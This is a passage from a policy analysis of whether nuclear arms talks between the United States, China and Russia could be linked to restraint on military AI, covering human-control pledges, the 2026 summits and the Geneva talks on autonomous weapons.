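In remarks to reporters that CEPA quotes, Sullivan described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach a "meeting of the minds" on any nuclear or AI issue. He did not claim that anyone had been about to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

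The sentence is narrower than both the American policy it came from and the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted a year later.

| Text | Whom it concerns | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
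| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All states with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI |

Because the American policy of 2022 includes the word "informing", it requires a person to take part in producing the critical information that reaches the president, such as a warning of attack. The 2024 sentence would allow software to produce that warning alone, as long as a person then decided what to do about it.

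Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports with 98 per cent confidence that missiles are coming. It then ranks three retaliatory strikes. The leader has six minutes to decide and picks the top one. The leader has kept the pledge even if the program mistook a rocket launch for an attack. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, considers such mistakes a particular danger because the secrecy of nuclear command leaves little data for training and testing AI. Kimball says that people under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

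The sentence also does not specify when a person has to decide. A leader who activated a system like Russia's Perimeter during a crisis could claim to have made the decision in advance, even though software would later determine whether the conditions for retaliation had been met.

This does not mean that the two governments intended to keep AI out of nuclear command. McGuire calls that reading "profoundly wrong." He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning, but says the president must still be the one to order a nuclear strike. Kimball would go much further and ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, but neither government has accepted such a rule.

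### Why the two governments could agree

The pledge did not require either side to cancel anything, and it is compatible with what US nuclear commanders said about AI before and after it. In October 2024, a few weeks before the Lima meeting, the commander of US nuclear forces praised the "decision advantage" that AI could provide. His successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission.

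The sentence also involved no inspections or exchange of data. That made it hard to check, but a government that disliked revealing anything about its nuclear forces could easily agree to it without revealing more.

Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's, which is the most important point for the question of linkage. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each thought human control was a good idea for its own reasons. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Later American conduct supports this reading. The Trump administration, which had little attachment to Biden's diplomacy, told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. It stated this as national policy and did not make it conditional on China.

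Washington worked for about two years to get the pledge, even though it required little. One explanation is that China, according to McGuire, is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Beijing probably worried less about losing a capability than about setting a precedent for discussing its nuclear forces with the United States. The pledge kept that precedent small because it was only a short statement of principle.

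China agreed to the sentence four months after it suspended arms control consultations over US arms sales to Taiwan, even though those sales had not stopped. Beijing therefore applied its Taiwan condition to regular talks about its arsenal, which it disliked, but not to a leaders' statement that it was willing to make. Governments can choose which parts of a relationship to link, and they may apply a seemingly principled condition only where it is convenient.

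The features that made the pledge possible also limit its value in a bargain. If both governments would keep people in charge anyway, neither has a reason to give up warheads for the other's promise.

Little followed in 2025. The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, but neither plan covered AI in nuclear command. RSIS considered it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit such uses while their relations were poor. It could not tell whether they were silent because they lacked interest or because they wanted to keep an advantage through ambiguity.

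### The United Nations resolution and Russia

Other governments tried to build on the pledge. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which deals with the dangers of building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. Its preamble takes note of the affirmation by China and the United States and urges other states to make similar declarations. The first operative paragraph "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command systems, including those with AI.

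The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Reporting on how states carry out these policies would be voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". The resolution calls for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one does not provide for inspections or link its measures to the size of arsenals.

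The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the opponents, must have abstained.

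The United States voted against a text that cited its own pledge. France and Britain also voted against it, although its preamble quotes their policy of keeping human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The principle of human control was probably not the main obstacle for these three. They may have objected to a demand from states without nuclear weapons, to oversight of entire command systems, or to the opening statement that only total elimination can guarantee safety from nuclear weapons. China, which had also accepted the narrow 2024 sentence, did not vote for this broader text either.

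Russia opposed the resolution in the committee vote on 6 November and again in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It also voted against a milder resolution on military AI in general, as did the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. That resolution, which mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France and Britain did not vote with the United States on it, and China neither opposed it nor abstained.

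Russia describes its own practice in terms closer to the pledge than its votes suggest. In a report for the 2026 review conference, quoted by Kimball, Russia stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach "an immutable constant". A "decisive role" is vaguer than control over the decision to use the weapons, and it might leave room for a system like Perimeter.

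By May 2026, all five powers Sullivan had addressed in 2023 had put some version of the principle in writing, though in separate texts with different meanings. The wording of any future condition would therefore matter. Russia might refuse if the United States required it to endorse the Biden-Xi sentence before nuclear talks could begin, but if a national statement were enough, it could reply that it had already made one.

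## The Washington and Shenzhen summits of 2026

Trump raised both AI and nuclear weapons with Xi at two summits in the autumn of 2026. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, where Putin joined them on the 19th. The Washington summit produced a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, and the Shenzhen summit produced a promise of a dialogue on nuclear risks that would include Russia. No known text from either summit makes one subject depend on the other.

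### What the two governments announced in Washington

American and Chinese officials prepared the AI agreement during trade talks. Before Xi arrived, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The two teams had exchanged views on AI by 21 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This is probably why both governments called the session planned for November the "next" exchange.

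After the summit, each government published its own account. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passages on AI. China's account is a list of eight points, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

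| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Three-way arms control talks | Trump called for them | Not mentioned |

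The two accounts nearly match on AI but differ on nuclear weapons. In its one line on the nuclear proposal, the White House said that Trump advocated arms control negotiations among the three powers (Sputnik's *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026) led with it). The Chinese foreign ministry's longer account covers trade, AI and Taiwan but omits arms control, as the Russian-language outlet RTVI pointed out. The American line does not include Xi's answer, so the accounts do not contradict each other. If Xi had agreed, the White House would very likely have announced it.

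China also agreed that the Chinese and US militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Associated Press found that the Chinese statement gave few details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Like the AI dialogue, the memorandum would be a confidence-building measure and would not limit either country's forces.

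The governments also disagreed about what to call the technology. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and went on writing "AI". The difference would matter far more in a treaty than it does in a dialogue. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a limit on such systems might restrict nothing that either military now operates. If the treaty used the word as Trump does, the limit could cover any drone with image-recognition software.

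Trump showed little interest in any limits. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. He added that the leaders had spent little time on the subject, according to the Emirati daily Al Bayan.

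If Trump's second remark is accurate, China asked for a limit on frontier AI, which would be new. But he gave no details, and he had said the opposite a few days earlier. In the Chinese account, reported in Hindustan Times' *Respect, fairness, reciprocity*, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. That sounds more like China's usual complaint about chip controls than a request for both sides to stop.

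### The incident channel, red lines and hotlines

The White House gave no date for the incident channel to start. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release.

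An "AI incident" could be a company's model breaking into a foreign bank, a military drone malfunctioning or software generating a false report. War on the Rocks mentions an example of the last from the spring of 2026, when an AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during American operations against Iran. Each kind of incident would involve different officials. Bessent and He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, handle economic policy, and neither government has announced who would answer a call about a military emergency.

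Two scholars had published more specific ideas shortly before the summit. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Their rules on attacks against nuclear command differ, since Jiang would ban autonomous attacks and Sisson would require a human to start any attack. The Straits Times also describes several proposals that reach beyond nuclear command:

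- Sisson would apply her rule to cyberattacks on other strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare systems.
- Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.
- Jiang also proposes a military hotline specifically for AI incidents.

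Jiang's hotline is meant for cases in which one country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity on a network and responds automatically, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A call could establish that the first action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The main doubt about a hotline is whether Chinese officials would answer it. They refused American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences to the Chinese system, in which nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If China took days to answer, the hotline would be no use during an exchange that lasts minutes, but it could still help in the following days, when leaders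 are deciding whether to retaliate further.

Washington and Moscow have made better use of their hotline, which they set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about election interference. But the hotline worked because leaders on both sides were willing to communicate. AI adds a difficulty, because a government that ordered an attack could blame it on a malfunction. The other side would need evidence, such as records of what the software did, which a military may not want to share.

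Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by the time of the Washington summit. None of the proposals requires an agreement on warheads, so the two governments could adopt Jiang's definition or his hotline while their nuclear talks remained stalled.

### A reported negotiation on AI in nuclear command

A week before the Shenzhen summit, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing AI in the nuclear field. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), which relays the report in Russian, the aim was an agreement to control how the three countries use AI in connection with nuclear weapons. They had spent several weeks trying to settle an agenda and had dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear programme from the list of topics.

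Kommersant also reports that Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China opposed putting it on the agenda. The United States wanted it on the agenda. Höller (2026) writes in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* that the Trump administration surprised many observers by pushing for talks on reductions.

Neither the newspaper's sources nor Peskov said that China offered to discuss AI to avoid discussing warheads, and any of the three governments may have proposed the AI topic. Such an offer would fit Beijing's behaviour in 2024, when it accepted the human-control pledge after breaking off talks about its arsenal.

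An article published in the same newspaper before the summit gives some idea of what an agreement could have contained. Zhou Bo, a Chinese security scholar, proposed three rules for the three powers:

1. No fully autonomous algorithm may initiate a nuclear strike.
2. AI may only play a supporting role in assessing threats.
3. The three countries develop common standards for protecting nuclear command against cyberattack.

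The first rule restates the 2024 pledge and would extend it to Russia. The second goes a little further, because it would rule out an early-warning system that reached its conclusions without human involvement. The third would be the hardest to agree on, because common standards would give each country some idea of how the others protect their networks, which would help an attacker.

### The Shenzhen declaration

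The three leaders issued a four-point declaration. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

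The text does not mention AI. Nothing published so far shows whether the South China Morning Post's report was wrong, the negotiators failed to agree, or they left the subject for later. The promised dialogue could include AI, since a faulty warning system that uses it is a nuclear risk.

The declaration also contains no timetable and no plan to negotiate warhead numbers. The sentence about nuclear war comes from Reagan and Gorbachev, and the five permanent members of the Security Council had already repeated it in January 2022. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Putin acknowledged after the meeting that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

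Even so, China's promise to join a nuclear dialogue with the other two was a real change. Before the summit, observers had doubted that Beijing would agree even to that. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the statement was "far from meaningful arms control" but "a reasonable down payment on stability", according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV. China could accept the declaration because it commits Beijing to discuss risks, which every nuclear power has, but not the size of its arsenal.

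### What Trump and Xi said about AI in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a separate meeting without Putin. No joint text on this part of the summit is known, so the evidence is what each side said about it.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. The next day he said they would "do some joint guardrails", "because there really is no third place" in the AI race. Bessent went further on CNBC, saying both presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he states the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

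The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* adds that Xi wanted more communication about these risks. In Washington, Xi had used almost the same phrase. His words are compatible with Bessent's description but don't confirm a specific rule about military operations.

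If Bessent described the understanding correctly, it covers much more than the 2024 pledge, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much less firm. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence after more than a year of work, whereas Bessent was speaking on television about a conversation. His CNBC remark first covers "any military decisions" and then only "major" actions. The word "involved" is also loose, since a commander who approves an overnight drone operation is involved in it even if software then picks every target. Jiang's worry about identical words with different meanings applies here, and the two governments do not yet have shared wording.

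The understanding did not depend on relief from American chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the rule. China still talked about AI that week, which supports the view that easing the controls has become less urgent for Beijing, at least as a condition for talks that require few concessions from it. Bessent said Chinese companies were placing few orders even for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence.

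Bessent also said there had been a "very robust discussion" about how to limit the growth of nuclear arsenals, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). He listed this alongside AI and trade but did not connect the subjects. He was presenting the AI understanding as a major achievement of the trip, so he would have had good reason to announce it if either president had won a concession on AI in return for one on nuclear arms, or the reverse.

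Whether the AI exchange promised for November took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Before the trip, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Korea Times also took the September wording to mean the leaders' meeting. If that meeting counts, the exchange took place on 19 November. But neither government is known to have reported a separate session in which officials worked on testing methods or the incident channel, the subjects on which the dialogue could produce something specific.

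### What each capital wants from nuclear talks

The United States wants China to accept limits. Trump said after Shenzhen that China was building nuclear weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace and would "catch us within 10 years", which exaggerates the speed of the build-up. At the rate implied by the Pentagon's forecast for 2030, China would have 1,400 to 1,600 warheads in a decade. To match the present American stockpile by then, it would have to add more than 300 a year, over three times that rate. But even 1,500 Chinese warheads in addition to Russia's would be a serious problem for American planners, who worry about facing two large nuclear rivals at once.

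China wants the United States and Russia to cut first. Its officials say the two countries have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun has called the demand that China join three-way talks unreasonable and unrealistic. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said in July that China keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and does not take part in an arms race. The argument about size is fair but incomplete, because Beijing has not said how far the other two would have to cut before it joined. They therefore cannot know what their cuts would gain them.

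China proposes that all five permanent members of the Security Council promise never to use nuclear weapons first. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that critics consider such a promise unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. It would require little change from China, because no first use is already its policy. It would require more of the United States, whose allies rely partly on the possibility that Washington would use nuclear weapons to defend them against a conventional attack.

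Russia says that a multilateral agreement must also include France and Britain. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the news agency TASS in May that Washington was obsessed with making China's participation a condition and was ignoring Beijing's position. He also complained that France and Britain refused to discuss limits on their weapons. The two countries mainly argue, as China does, that their arsenals are too small. They may also fear that Washington would make concessions on Ukraine to get Russia's agreement on nuclear weapons.

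Each condition requires a concession from governments that have already refused it. Washington wants China to join the talks, China wants deep American and Russian cuts first, and Moscow wants two American allies, Britain and France, to take part. Russia's position is the most flexible because its condition applies only to multilateral talks, and in 2025 it offered to keep the New START limits with the United States alone.

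To get around the problem of numbers, ECFR suggests that the United States, Russia and China promise to observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has observed that China would probably stay below that limit even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. China would have formal equality without giving anything up, and the United States would have some assurance about how far the Chinese build-up could go. However, the limit would not cap warheads, because one missile can carry several, and ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

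Advance notice of missile launches would be easier. Russia has such agreements with both the United States and China, so only an American-Chinese one is missing. China has rejected calls to sign new agreements, but it voluntarily warned the United States before another missile test over the Pacific in 2026. It could also set up a round-the-clock centre for such messages, like those in Washington and Moscow. American officials used theirs on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the US alert was not aimed at Russia.

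### Golden Dome

Trump's planned missile defence system could undermine even this modest step. Zhou Bo argues that governments give notice of missile tests to prevent false alarms, and trust that the other side will not use the information to practise shooting the missiles down. If the United States puts interceptors in orbit, he writes, that trust collapses. Washington would learn when and where to expect a Chinese missile just as it was developing the means to destroy one soon after launch.

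Zhou writes as an individual scholar, but his objection follows from the small size of China's arsenal. He doubts that Golden Dome would work, and points out that Iranian missiles and drones repeatedly got through American and Israeli air defences. But Beijing has to decide now how many missiles to build for the 2030s, and it cannot be sure that the system will fail.

Moscow had made restraint in missile defence a condition of its 2025 offer on New START. Neither the Shenzhen declaration nor China's list from the Washington summit mentions missile defence. The subject is still likely to come up as soon as the promised dialogue turns from risks to warhead numbers, because neither Russia nor China can judge how many warheads it needs without knowing how many the United States could stop.

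Golden Dome is in some ways a better subject for linkage than AI. Interceptors in orbit directly affect how much of a retaliatory strike would get through, and other countries can track satellites with their own radars and telescopes, though they may struggle to tell what a satellite carries. Perkovich's proposal to trade limits on interceptors for limits on missiles would address the Chinese and Russian objection, while a promise to keep people involved in military decisions would not.

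## Conventional weapons: the Geneva talks on autonomous arms

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, American, Russian and Chinese diplomats were also in Geneva, where 128 states were deciding what to do about weapons that choose their own targets. These talks are about conventional arms and the protection of civilians, but some of these weapons could threaten nuclear forces. Every participant has a veto, so the talks provide recent evidence of what happens to a demand for AI restraint when major military powers dislike it.

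### The mandate and the definition

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols set specific rules for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that opposed one. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

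Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, and many armed drones fall outside the definition because an operator chooses the target and fires, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

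The draft has two tiers. States would prohibit systems that they cannot use in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. A weapon that attacked any vehicle in a city, civilian or military, would belong in this tier. States would regulate the remaining systems by requiring human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability for the results. An anti-radar drone confined to an empty stretch of desert would probably fall under these rules.

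### What changed in September 2026

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding agreement. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, he presented a revision, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

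He had already made concessions. He had dropped one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Another paragraph had required states to ensure an understanding of these systems, but now required only that the systems "can be understood". He left the paragraphs on the human role for an informal meeting that evening.

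On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian objections had put the whole document in question. According to a later Washington Post account, relayed by the Russian news site The Insider, the two delegations then pushed for changes for about 15 hours, after the UN cameras had gone off and civil society observers had left the room. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations. The group then adopted its report by consensus.

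The table compares the earlier drafts with the adopted text. It draws on the Post's account, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and delegates' statements from the following week, as recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
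|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Included | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | Included | No reference |
| Design and development of weapons | Included | No reference |
| Scope | All international law | International humanitarian law only |
| Human role | Control and judgement, and reportedly a human check of certain targets that AI had identified | Control and judgement, reportedly without the check |

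The evidence for most of these changes is strong. Brazil's delegate said that every previous version of the rolling text had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, and Panama's delegate regretted that ethical considerations had been dropped. On 3 September, Armenia had praised the safeguards on reliability, so they were deleted at the very end.

The removal of the human check is less certain. It rests on the Post's three sources and the documents it reviewed, and Human Rights Watch did not include it in its list of deletions. Panama complained that the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which may refer to the same passage. Accounts of the Post's report differ on how much the clause covered. The Insider describes a check of the targets AI had selected, while Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* limits it to "certain military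 targets". The narrower version is more plausible, because requiring a person to approve every target would have banned all autonomous weapons, including those the second tier was supposed to regulate.

The adopted wording still requires human control and judgement, which people can exercise "directly or indirectly", as Italy's delegate put it. For example, a commander might send 50 drones to search an area for two hours and attack any air-defence radar they find. A rule of human approval would require someone to confirm each radar before a drone struck it. Under the adopted wording, the commander could argue that choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target was enough control.

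### The reasons for the deletions and the replies

The United States presented its concerns as a matter of legal accuracy. Its delegate said on 3 September that anything the text called a legal principle had to be stated correctly, and that states are party to different treaties. After the adoption, he said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a state should review a weapon it has modified.

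This could justify some of the deletions, such as that of "explainability", an engineering term without a settled meaning in the law of war. It is a weaker reason for dropping predictability, because existing law already requires an attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot judge that harm. Brazil objected that the report did not even restate the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

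Russia opposes any new restrictions. Its delegate argued that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Some of these weapons may reduce harm, as Russia claims, but a state could show this only by testing their reliability, and the adopted report no longer mentions reliability.

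Both powers also have a military reason to avoid a strict rule, though neither cited it in these debates. According to the Post, American forces used Anthropic's AI to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A single team checking them one by one would have less than a minute and a half for each. The Pentagon requires "appropriate" human judgement in its own directive on autonomous weapons, so Washington mainly objects to an international rule that would define what is appropriate.

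### The November decision

The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on the 21st. Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties would decide only at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

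The Ukrainian news site LB.ua said in a headline that Russia had blocked an agreement, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Both descriptions are partly right. Russia and the United States prevented any commitment to a treaty, and some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom. But the parties agreed for the first time to write an instrument of some kind.

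The result is closest to what Washington requested. In September the American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate with more time for legal and technical work, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". At the end of 2026 there is no protocol on autonomous weapons, and the experts' September report is not binding.

### Who gains from a veto

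By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, approved a call for negotiations with the support of 163 states. In Geneva, however, a few states could still block negotiations by objecting.

A demand for strict human control can wreck an agreement under these rules. If Austria had refused to accept any report that did not require human approval of every target, the United States and Russia would almost certainly have rejected that requirement, and three years of work would have ended without a text. Weakening the draft risked losing the support of other states. On 3 September Switzerland called the revision a minimum and warned that any further dilution would put "the package as a whole in jeopardy". Brazil said wholesale deletions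 would be "untenable".

Further deletions followed, and Switzerland and Brazil still joined the consensus. A few days later Switzerland called the outcome "a positive development" but regretted the deletions. The states that wanted a treaty probably accepted the cuts because they had much more to lose if the talks produced no report, which let the United States and Russia demand more. Without a report, those two countries could continue developing their weapons under existing law, which Russia already considered sufficient. Supporters of a treaty would have lost the only text they had after a decade of talks.

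Supporters of a treaty could strengthen their bargaining position by threatening to leave the Geneva talks and negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) that governments had negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in independent processes, where no opponent had a veto. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either ban. Singapore's delegate warned that a treaty on autonomous weapons without the states most able to build them would "hardly be considered effective". Russia called work in other forums counterproductive, so the threat may put some pressure on it. But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also opposed moving the talks elsewhere.

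The veto is a strong reason not to make a nuclear agreement depend on the Geneva talks. If Washington and Moscow agreed that a warhead limit would take effect only once a protocol on autonomous weapons existed, any of the other 126 parties could hold up their nuclear deal. Either government could also block the protocol to escape the warhead limit without openly rejecting it. Russia's Article 9 condition on START II had a similar weakness, but it depended on only one outside decision, by the US Senate.

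### Why conventional AI weapons matter to nuclear talks

Conventional weapons can affect a nuclear balance. Klare (2020) warns in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* that swarms of autonomous drones could hunt submarines, radars and command centres at the start of a war. Some command centres direct both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that the nuclear scholar James Acton calls "entanglement". An attacker might hit such a centre only to disrupt air defences, but the other side could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack and launch its own nuclear weapons before losing them.

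In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia on trucks, launched them near several air bases and damaged long-range bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack of this kind need not cause the escalation Klare fears. But the Ukrainian attack did not damage the missiles and submarines that carry most of Russia's deployed warheads, and an attack that threatened those would be much more dangerous.

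The Geneva text would do little to prevent autonomous weapons from attacking the mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. Humanitarian law protects civilians, and a missile launcher is a legitimate military target in war. A drone that reliably recognised mobile launchers and attacked nothing else could satisfy every requirement in the earlier drafts. Even the ICRC's stricter proposal, which would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", would allow attacks on launchers.

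Two of the reported deletions have some bearing on nuclear risk. Greater predictability would make a drone less likely to hit a shared command centre by mistake. Human approval of targets would give someone a chance to recognise such a centre. It would also slow an attack on many launchers at once, though it would not stop a government that had decided to destroy them.

Klare proposes a more direct remedy, an agreement among the major powers to prevent swarm attacks on missile submarines, mobile missiles and other retaliatory forces. Such an agreement would suit a package deal better than a general rule on autonomous weapons, because it would protect the weapons that a warhead limit leaves in place. Also, only the nuclear powers concerned would need to agree to it. China and Russia worry about their mobile missiles, and the United States keeps a large share of its deployed warheads on submarines,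 so each would gain some protection.

The ban would still leave a large gap because it would not cover tracking. An underwater drone that follows a submarine and reports its position does not attack anything, so it would break neither Klare's rule nor any Geneva rule on autonomous weapons. An attacker could track submarines this way for years and then destroy them with ordinary torpedoes. Negotiators would have to limit tracking as well to protect second-strike forces.

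No state is known to have formally proposed linking the Geneva talks to nuclear arms negotiations. The American, Russian and Chinese delegates did not mention nuclear forces when they discussed the next mandate in September. In November, American diplomats in Geneva resisted committing to binding rules in the same week that Bessent announced the understanding with Xi on military AI. Washington can hold both positions because the understanding is loosely worded. But Washington will not let 127 other governments define human control, and it may be just as reluctant to let Moscow or Beijing define it in a nuclear treaty.

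## Draft AI agreements with triggers and exits

Researchers have drafted agreements to limit AI and proposed ways for countries to make their promises about AI credible. These are the closest models for a clause that would end nuclear limits because of what a party does with AI. They address many of the questions such a clause would raise, such as what counts as a violation, who decides, and what a state loses if it violates the agreement or leaves. But they mainly concern AI agreements, and none makes warhead limits depend on a state keeping its AI commitments.

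### When limits on AI would end

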